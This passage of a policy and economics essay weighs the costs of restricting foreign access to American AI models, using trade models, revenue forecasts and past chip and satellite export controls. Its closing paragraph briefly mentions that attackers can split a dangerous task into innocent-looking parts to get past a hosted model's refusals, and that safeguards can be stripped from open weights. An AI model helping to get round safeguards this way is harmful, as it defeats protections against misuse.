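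Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose controls on model access, wrote that all three announcements were responses to the American policy. This is plausible for the marketing, and almost certainly true of Sakana's slogan. But the order can't have caused the development of GLM-5.2 or Rio's model, because preparing such a model takes weeks or months. The letter arrived early on Saturday morning, Beijing time, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same day. At most, the order affected when the developers published their models and how they described them.

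Their broader evidence has the same problem. They note that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, but both did so in 2025, before the order. They also cite the growing share of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, but that share had been rising for more than a year, so an 18-day interruption cannot explain the rise.

European politicians also cited the order as proof that Europe depended too heavily on American technology. CEPA quotes Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, who called for Europe to reserve its market mainly for European technology. The EU had announced a plan for technological sovereignty before the order, so here too the American action strengthened an existing policy. Whether such policies create new producers in the long run is a separate question.

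The announcements show that suppliers expected some customers to care about political risk. A lower risk of losing access could be one of the differences between varieties that buyers value. For example, a European bank choosing between two equally capable models has a reason to prefer one that it can download and keep.

### Evidence on switching

No developer or marketplace appears to have published figures on what foreign customers did during the 18 days. Even with such figures, the episode would be a weak test of a ban on foreign access, because Americans lost the same models at the same time.

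Customers also had little time to become dependent on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. They could return to Opus 4.8, which many had presumably been using the week before. It was probably a close substitute, as earlier Claude versions were for each other. Customers who wanted a different developer could use GPT-5.5 or another American model. The order removed two varieties of one company's product and left the rest of the American supply in place, so probably few customers moved to Chinese models because of it.

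Anthropic's revenue gives an upper limit on the direct loss. Revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If a third came from abroad, as in 2025, foreign customers spent about $760 million in an average 18-day period. Only the part that would have gone to the two suspended models was at risk, and some of that went to Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and Opus $25, so a customer who switched to Opus and used the same number of output tokens would have paid half as much for those tokens.

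Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter, with no obvious lasting damage from the order. Revenue might have risen faster without the order, and the foreign share could have fallen, but any loss of customers was small compared with the growth in demand.

Comparing American and foreign use of Fable 5 after July 1 would be more informative. Both groups of customers had lost the same models for the same period, but only the foreign customers had learned that Washington considered them a risk. If foreign use recovered more slowly, distrust would be a likely reason. Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell its models probably have the data.

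Investors' expectations are another indirect source. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares FutureSearch's forecasts from before the order with those it made on June 18, while the order was still in force.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion |
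| Chance of a stock market listing before May 21, 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |
| Company value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Company value 90 days after listing, low case | $750 billion | $627 billion |

FutureSearch attributed the higher median value to SpaceX's successful listing and the worse low case to the order. It reasoned that investors would worry more about the government's demonstrated ability to switch off the company's best product than about lost customers. After the order ended, the low case recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before the median date forecast during the order.

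These figures are one firm's judgments, not measurements of what customers did, and they cover Anthropic's total revenue without separating out foreign sales. They are consistent with a short interruption having a small effect, but give little guidance about the effect of a year-long order.

A second order might also cut off only foreign customers. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreigners next time, it could keep serving Americans and would keep most of its revenue. The disruption to American users, which gave the government a strong reason to end the June order quickly, would be much smaller.

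### Access graded by capability and country

Some analysts expect the government to restrict how foreigners use American models instead of cutting them off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American systems. Most customers would have broad access to models below the frontier. Close allies would get the strongest models sooner and with firmer guarantees, while other countries would get them later, with more monitoring, or not at all.

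The article compares this with arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment and sold allies a less capable version. A fighter aircraft stays largely the same after delivery, but the owner of a hosted model can change its abilities, monitor its use or withdraw it at any time. Hosted access therefore allows finer distinctions than exports of chips or weights, which the seller no longer controls once they are abroad.

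Parts of such a system already exist. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are in effect two grades of one model, and Anthropic has since added a third. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never gives the model instructions directly, and so cannot ask it to write an attack. The service separates the useful product from the dangerous one, which a ban based on nationality does not do.

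So far, access depends more on a customer's organisation and intended use than on its country. Fable 5 returned on the same day to every country that Anthropic serves. But the organisations first approved for Mythos 5 were all American, and ENISA had to wait until September. At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick also proposed privileged access to the latest models for "trusted partners", according to CEPA.

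The demand estimates from OpenRouter imply that if foreign customers received every American frontier model even three months late, American developers' sales abroad could fall by about half relative to those of a foreign rival that did not delay its releases. Lower prices could offset part of this loss, and large companies with long contracts would probably react less than OpenRouter's customers.

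Delays also harm security. Chatham House argues that denying foreign safety institutes and allied governments access to new models weakens the evidence and cooperation needed in a shared crisis. A flaw in widely used software threatens Americans even if the company that failed to fix it is German.

The Chicago article itself doubts that the United States could impose such a ranking by decree. Access to American models is valuable only while they are clearly better than the alternatives, and allies will accept dependence only if they trust the terms. The article therefore recommends that the United States tell allies in advance what determines their level of access, when it may be restricted and how they are protected against sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would commit to common security standards and limits on passing access to others. The conditions that ended the June order set out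 Anthropic's obligations to the American government but give foreign customers no comparable assurance, and they leave the government free to impose the controls again.

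## What trade models and past controls say about restricting access

The June order was too short to show what a lasting cut-off would do. Krugman's formulas give a rough idea of what buyers would lose, and later models include how rival producers would respond. Governments have restricted other products for much longer, and economists have measured some of the effects.

### What buyers would lose

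In the earlier example of Krugman's 1980 model, one country makes 30 varieties, the other makes 10, and free trade gives everyone all 40. If incomes stay the same, welfare is proportional to n^(1/(σ−1)), where n is the number of varieties on sale. If trade stops, each country loses

1 − (varieties left / varieties before)^(1/(σ−1)).

For the smaller country, with σ at 5, this is 1 − (10/40)^(1/4), or about 29%.

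| | Varieties left | Loss if σ = 5 | Loss if σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller country | 10 of 40 | 29% | 7% |
| Larger country | 30 of 40 | 7% | 1.5% |

With σ at 20, the varieties are close substitutes. People who lose three quarters of them can buy more of the rest and be nearly as well off as before. Denying access therefore does the most harm when the remaining products are poor replacements.

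The formula also works for a country that has no developers of its own. If 30 of the 40 AI models on sale in Brazil were American, Brazilian buyers would lose 29% from an American ban. If only 10 were American, they would lose 7%. When models differ in quality, the formula uses the remaining suppliers' share of spending instead of their share of varieties. A country that spent 90% of its AI budget on American models would therefore lose about 44%.

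These losses assume that people spend all their income on AI models. If they spend only a fixed share, that share multiplies the exponent. At a share of 1%, the smaller country's loss drops from 29% to about 0.35% of income, and the larger country's to 0.07%.

Such small figures may be misleading when many industries use the input. The formula assumes that the rest of the economy works as well as before, but a company that has built its software or customer service around a model may have to redo much of that work. A cut-off could also slow the spread of knowledge. In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025) calculated the gains from all trade with a similar standard formula, extended to cover purchases between industries. Adding the effects of trade on research and the spread of knowledge made the gains 4.8 times as large for the United States and 5.8 times as large for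 China.

The result also depends heavily on σ. Gross margins at MiniMax and Anthropic implied values of about 5.6 and 1.2, respectively. At 1.2, the smaller country would lose nearly 7% of its income, even though it spent only 1% of that income on AI models. Because the range is so wide, the formula is useful for comparing the losses from different cut-offs but not for estimating their size.

### How a barrier moves developers

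So far the number of developers in each country has stayed fixed. In Krugman's version with two industries and transport costs, workers can move into an industry when it becomes more profitable. His formula for the numbers of firms can be rewritten in shares:

s_n = ½ + [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)](s − ½).

Here s is the larger market's share of demand and s_n is its share of firms. φ measures the openness of trade, from 0 for no trade to 1 for free trade, and is the same quantity as r in the earlier formula. The formula holds as long as both countries have some firms.

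In the earlier example, with s at 0.6 and φ at 0.5, the larger market had 80% of the firms. If φ falls to 0.2, its share falls to 65%, and the smaller market's share rises to 35%. Barriers weaken the home market effect because firms in the smaller country face less competition from imports.

In that calculation, both markets close equally, but under an export control American developers lose foreign customers while foreign developers can still sell to Americans. The results below use the same assumptions, with σ at 5 and φ starting at 0.5 in both directions. The welfare changes include only what people get from their spending on this industry.

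| Barrier | Smaller market's share of firms | Buyers in the smaller market | Buyers in the larger market |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ falls to 0.2 in both directions | 35% | −5% | −5% |
| φ falls to 0.2 for the larger country's exports only | 65% | +5% | −7% |
| Ban on the larger country's exports, before firms respond | 20% | −24% | 0% |
| The same ban, after firms respond | 80% | +7% | −10% |

A ban at first leaves foreign buyers 24% worse off. But firms in the smaller country now have their home market to themselves and can still export, so new firms start up there until profits disappear. Foreign buyers end up better off than before the ban, because more varieties are made locally and buyers no longer pay to import them. Anthony Venables studied such one-sided barriers in 1987. *Import Liberalization as Export Destruction* (Breinlich, Leromain and colleagues, 2026) reports that he found opening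 a market to imports may reduce a country's welfare. A foreign export ban has the opposite effect to opening the market, so it may raise the country's welfare.

This is a poor forecast for frontier AI, because it assumes that anyone in either country can pay the same fixed cost and produce an equally good model. A country without enough chips, capital or researchers would stay near the 24% loss for a long time. The two results for the ban are still useful as extremes. The harder it is for new developers to enter, the longer a ban hurts its target and the less it hurts the country that imposes it.

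### Protection that promotes exports

Krugman made a related argument in 1984 with a model of a few large firms. A country that keeps out imports gives its own firm more sales at home. If the firm's costs fall as its output grows, those extra sales also make it more competitive abroad, and its exports rise. The foreign firm loses sales, so its costs rise and it becomes less competitive everywhere.

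An export ban does the same for a foreign rival, without any action by the rival's government. Suppose the United States, the rival's home country and a third country are each worth $10 billion a year in sales. An American developer has 60% of each market and its rival has 40%, and both spend a third of their revenue on development. The American developer earns $18 billion and spends $6 billion on development, while the rival earns $12 billion and spends $4 billion. If Washington bans sales to the rival's country and the rival picks up all of them, the two developers' revenues and development budgets swap. The rival can then spend more on improving its models, and may also gain customers in the third country and the United States.

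Breinlich and colleagues tested Krugman's mechanism on American manufacturing. In 2000, Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations, which removed the threat of a sudden rise in tariffs on Chinese goods. The threatened rise differed by industry, so some American industries faced much more new competition than others. The researchers compared the change in each American industry's export growth with the change in other rich countries.

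Export growth slowed more in the industries that had lost more protection. If average costs did not depend on output, more imports should not have reduced an industry's exports. Breinlich and colleagues estimated that the policy reduced 2007 exports by 13% more in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Cheaper Chinese parts had an opposite effect of similar size. In their full model, total exports still rose relative to GDP, and American real income rose by 0.068%, about 30% less than it would have without increasing returns.

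This is good evidence that losing sales in one market can reduce sales in others. It bears less directly on AI, because the study covers goods, and American firms lost customers at home rather than abroad. Its results also can't show whether increasing returns came from variety, as in Krugman's 1980 paper, or from sources such as research or knowledge shared within an industry. Breinlich and colleagues cite an earlier study of American industries in 1970 that found little sign that protection promoted exports.

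A blockade during the Napoleonic Wars is a closer historical parallel to an export ban. It partly shielded French cotton spinners from British competition. The economist Réka Juhász found that areas with more protection built up more mechanised spinning, that the difference lasted, and that French cotton exports later grew. However, the French could already use mechanised spinning technology.

### Slowing a rival and funding research

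Ma and colleagues studied the main trade-off in technology controls. Exports spread knowledge to a rival but also pay for the exporter's research. To measure the spread of knowledge, they compared trade with patent citations, which show whose inventions later inventors drew on. They used the growth of other countries' exports and improvements in air freight to isolate changes in trade that knowledge flows had not caused. When a country imported 10% more from another, it cited that country's patents about 3% more often.

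They then built a model of 17 large economies and the rest of the world, and treated American export controls as taxes on sales to China in six sectors with military uses, including computers and electronics. The table also gives the tariffs that would be best for the United States under different aims. The last three rows include both import tariffs and export taxes or subsidies.

| American policy toward China | US real income | Chinese real income |
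|---|---|---|
| 30% export tax in six sectors | −0.06% | −0.39% |
| 100% export tax in six sectors | −0.05% | −0.82% |
| Best tariffs for US income | +3.95% | +6.49% |
| Best tariffs for US income if research cannot change | +0.35% | −0.12% |
| Tariffs chosen partly to lower Chinese income | +1.43% | −1.05% |

The controls hurt both countries, but they hurt China several times as much as the United States. If the United States cared only about its own income, it would subsidise exports, by 65% in computers and electronics, because larger sales would pay for more research. China would gain even more from the subsidies than the United States would. The recommended export taxes in that sector become high enough to stop trade only when lowering Chinese income is a goal in itself.

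However, Ma and colleagues assumed that the United States would give up a tenth of a percentage point of its own income to reduce China's by one point. By their own figures, switching from subsidies to near-bans lowers US income by 2.52 points and China's by 7.54, which is worthwhile only if Washington would give up at least a third of a point for each point China loses. The near-bans are therefore not the better choice at the weight they assumed.

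For computers and electronics, the 30% tax lowers Chinese technology by 2.2%, Chinese research by 1.2% and American research by 1.1%. Krugman's 1984 argument suggests that research should increase in the protected country, and Ma and colleagues find this in some other sectors.

Almost all of China's loss comes from slower technological progress. If technology could not change, the 30% tax would reduce China's income by only 0.03%. The estimate therefore depends on how much of a country's new knowledge comes from what it buys. An engineer can take an imported machine apart, but a customer of a hosted AI model sees only its answers. Distillation turns those answers into knowledge, while published research and open weights spread whether or not the United States sells access. An export tax also raises revenue, unlike a ban on access.

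### How firms responded to earlier controls

In 2007, the United States restricted exports to China of goods that could contribute to its military. Officials removed 18 of the 77 product categories on the draft list after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracks Chinese firms that had imported restricted products and, for comparison, firms that had imported only the exempted ones.

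The affected firms' imports of restricted products from the United States fell by about 90%. Their imports from all countries combined fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the difference. The firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers, who had a better chance of selling replacements, more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies.

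The controls thus denied Chinese firms the products and also pushed them to innovate. The study doesn't establish that the replacements were as good as the American products, and a patent application may never lead to a useful product. Officials had considered each product's military value and whether other countries could supply it, so the exempted goods were not a random sample. Liu and colleagues found similar results with other comparison methods.

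Export controls also hurt American sellers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership*, studied firms whose Chinese customers the US government had put on its export control lists. The sellers' share prices fell 2.5 percentage points more than expected, a total loss in value of $130 billion. Over the next three years, they found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries, and their revenue, profits and employment fell compared with similar firms. The Chinese customers turned to Chinese suppliers, and those customers' suppliers outside the United States earned more.

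The sellers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably because they feared those firms would pass the products on. Anthropic similarly went further than the June order required when it shut out Americans. But a chip supplier may have designed its product for one large customer, while an AI developer can usually sell the same access to someone else, especially if computing power is scarce, so developers would probably replace lost customers more easily than the sellers in this study did.

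### Chips and satellites

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls (Associated Press, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% and that of its Chinese rival Huawei at 28% in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Huang and IDC may define the market differently. Huang had also said in 2025 that Nvidia's share had already fallen to zero, which doesn't fit IDC's figures.

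Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). IDC attributed Nvidia's difficulties to American restrictions and to China's promotion of its own chips. These causes are hard to separate because the controls of October 2022 gave China a stronger reason to pursue technological self-sufficiency, which had already been its policy for years. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls sped up Chinese efforts to "design out" American technology.

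Nvidia did not quickly regain its Chinese customers when the controls were relaxed. By the time President Trump agreed to let it sell its H200 chip in China, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy local chips. In July 2026, an American official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries but had to keep most of the chips they were allowed to buy outside mainland China. In November, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). After a seller withdraws, the buyer's government may therefore close the market.

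Export controls on American communications satellites are an older precedent. In 1999, the United States began to regulate these satellites as munitions, after a congressional inquiry into whether American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets. Even sales to allies then needed State Department licences. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded with satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts, much as Sakana advertised its AI model after the June order.

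American manufacturers lost market share in the following years, and the industry blamed the rules. Analysts disagree about how much of the loss the rules caused. Demand for satellites slumped at about the same time, after the telecoms boom, and European manufacturers already had competitive products and government support. Because the rules also covered friendly countries, they gave European firms a selling point with customers who posed no threat to the United States. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export controls but continued to bar sales to China.

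### Lost revenue and research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes broad chip controls, bases its case on increasing returns. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* describes a firm that has $400,000 in fixed costs, spends $10,000 to make each unit, and sells each for about $14,500. The firm earns a $50,000 profit if it sells 100 units but loses $62,500 if export controls limit it to 75.

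ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to the whole industry. If American firms had lost all their sales in China in 2024, their revenue would have been $77 billion lower. They spent 17.7% of revenue on research, so ITIF estimates that research spending would have fallen by about $14 billion. Most of the lost sales would have gone to firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan, and about $9 billion to Chinese firms.

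ITIF projected these effects by assuming that rivals would replace every lost sale and that firms would keep spending the same share of revenue on research. The Chinese gain would be larger if Chinese firms took more than their existing share of the market, as they have recently done in AI chips. The American loss would be smaller if American firms found other customers or had spare cash for research.

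CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined actual research spending by 30 large chip companies. Firms affected by the October 2022 controls raised their research spending by 68% over two years, compared with 27% for the others. The affected firms also sold the chips and equipment used for AI, so they benefited most from the AI boom, which may explain the result, according to the study. The increase shows that controls don't necessarily reduce research spending in absolute terms, but the firms might have spent even more without them.

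For AI models, ITIF's argument is weak against a ban limited to China, where American developers officially sell almost nothing, but much stronger against a ban on all foreigners. If a third of Anthropic's revenue comes from abroad, losing it would cut the company's development money by about a third, unless it could sell the same computing power to Americans. The argument also applies mainly to lasting bans, because investors can cover a few months of lost sales.

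### The case for limits

A security control may be right even if it lowers national income, because its purpose is to prevent harms such as war, sabotage and cyberattacks. Ma and colleagues and ITIF both left those harms out of their calculations. On the earlier assumptions, Anthropic's foreign customers bring in about $19 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. If one attack with an AI model could do $1 trillion of damage, a ban on foreign access would need to reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by about two percentage points to offset the lost $19 billion. This rough calculation ignores what foreign customers would lose.

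The security case for a ban is weaker when attackers can switch to other models. If half of the attackers who lost access could use another model equally well, the threat from those attackers would have to be about four points for the ban to achieve the same reduction. A ban is therefore easiest to defend when a model can do something dangerous that no foreign or open-weight model can do, and it becomes harder to defend as other models catch up.

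The value of a delay also depends on how fast AI progresses. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that many decisions about chip controls depend on this. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI will soon accelerate toward superintelligence, but if progress levels off, followers will catch up anyway and the lasting effect of the controls will be lost markets.

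A second reason for limits is that they may slow copying. In Krugman's model of technology transfer, slower copying also raises the leader's relative wages. Suppose a rival can distil a new AI model three months after release, at which point the developer's margin disappears, and a ban on foreign sales cuts the developer's revenue by a third. The developer still gains from the ban if it delays the copy by more than six weeks, because two thirds of the revenue for more than four and a half months exceeds full revenue for three months.

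But American developers already bar Chinese customers, and the distillation campaigns happened anyway. To stop projects as small as the Shanghai researchers', which used about 5,000 answers, a ban would have to close nearly every account that could pass answers on. Large campaigns use billions of tokens, so developers have a better chance of detecting them by volume without cutting off whole countries.

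Supporters of limits also argue that Chinese developers lack the chips to replace American suppliers abroad. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) found that the controls had not stopped Chinese firms from building competitive models, but had left them with very little AI infrastructure outside China. DeepSeek had to restrict API access after its R1 model succeeded in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to serve everyone. If foreign customers cannot get enough computing from Chinese companies, a ban gives those companies less extra revenue than Krugman's 1984 argument suggests.

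The shortage has since eased somewhat. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If IDC's market shares count chips rather than dollars, Huawei supplied about 560,000 in China in the first half of 2026. Some of these may contain stockpiled parts, since a shell company had illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

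Open weights are a bigger problem for the argument, because they let other companies run Chinese models on American chips. A shortage of Chinese chips therefore limits Chinese companies' revenue abroad more than it limits the use of their models.

### Full bans, graded access and limits on use

A full ban removes every American variety, so it has the largest effect in the cut-off formula. Suppose 30 of the 40 models on sale in a country are American and σ is 5. Buyers lose 29% if all 30 are removed, but only 1.3% if two are. If those two were the best models, the loss would be larger because they would account for more of the spending, but the other American models would still compete with foreign ones. A full ban also protects foreign developers from American competition in every part of the market, from translation to advanced programming.

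Cooperation between governments can make a ban harder to avoid. Chip manufacturers need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced chips, and few alternatives existed. According to AI Frontiers, restrictions on such equipment have been more successful than restrictions on AI chips. But Crosignani and colleagues note that Chinese firms bought more of ASML's other machines until the Dutch government restricted those too. No similar agreement could cover all strong AI models as long as Chinese developers publish theirs.

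The chip controls were at first a form of graded access, because Nvidia could sell China chips it had slowed to meet the American limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these, the H800. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as proof that controls did not prevent a competitive model. But DeepSeek used American chips, so its success is better evidence of where the United States set the limit than of what a stricter limit would have done.

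The government has since allowed much better chips. It approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). A mistake in grading hosted access would be easier to correct than a mistake in grading chips, because the buyer keeps the chips.

Limits on selected uses target the danger directly. Even ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supports barring sales of advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, though not to the whole Chinese market. But a seller of goods rarely knows what happens to them after delivery. The 2007 rule required licences only for military uses, yet many exporters avoided any sale that might break it, and American exports of the listed products to the affected firms nearly stopped.

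A developer that hosts its AI model can refuse dangerous requests no matter who sends them, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. An attacker may get around this by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. But ordinary foreign customers keep their access and help pay for development, so foreign rivals still face American competition. A developer cannot restrict open weights this way, because anyone who has downloaded them can remove the safeguards.
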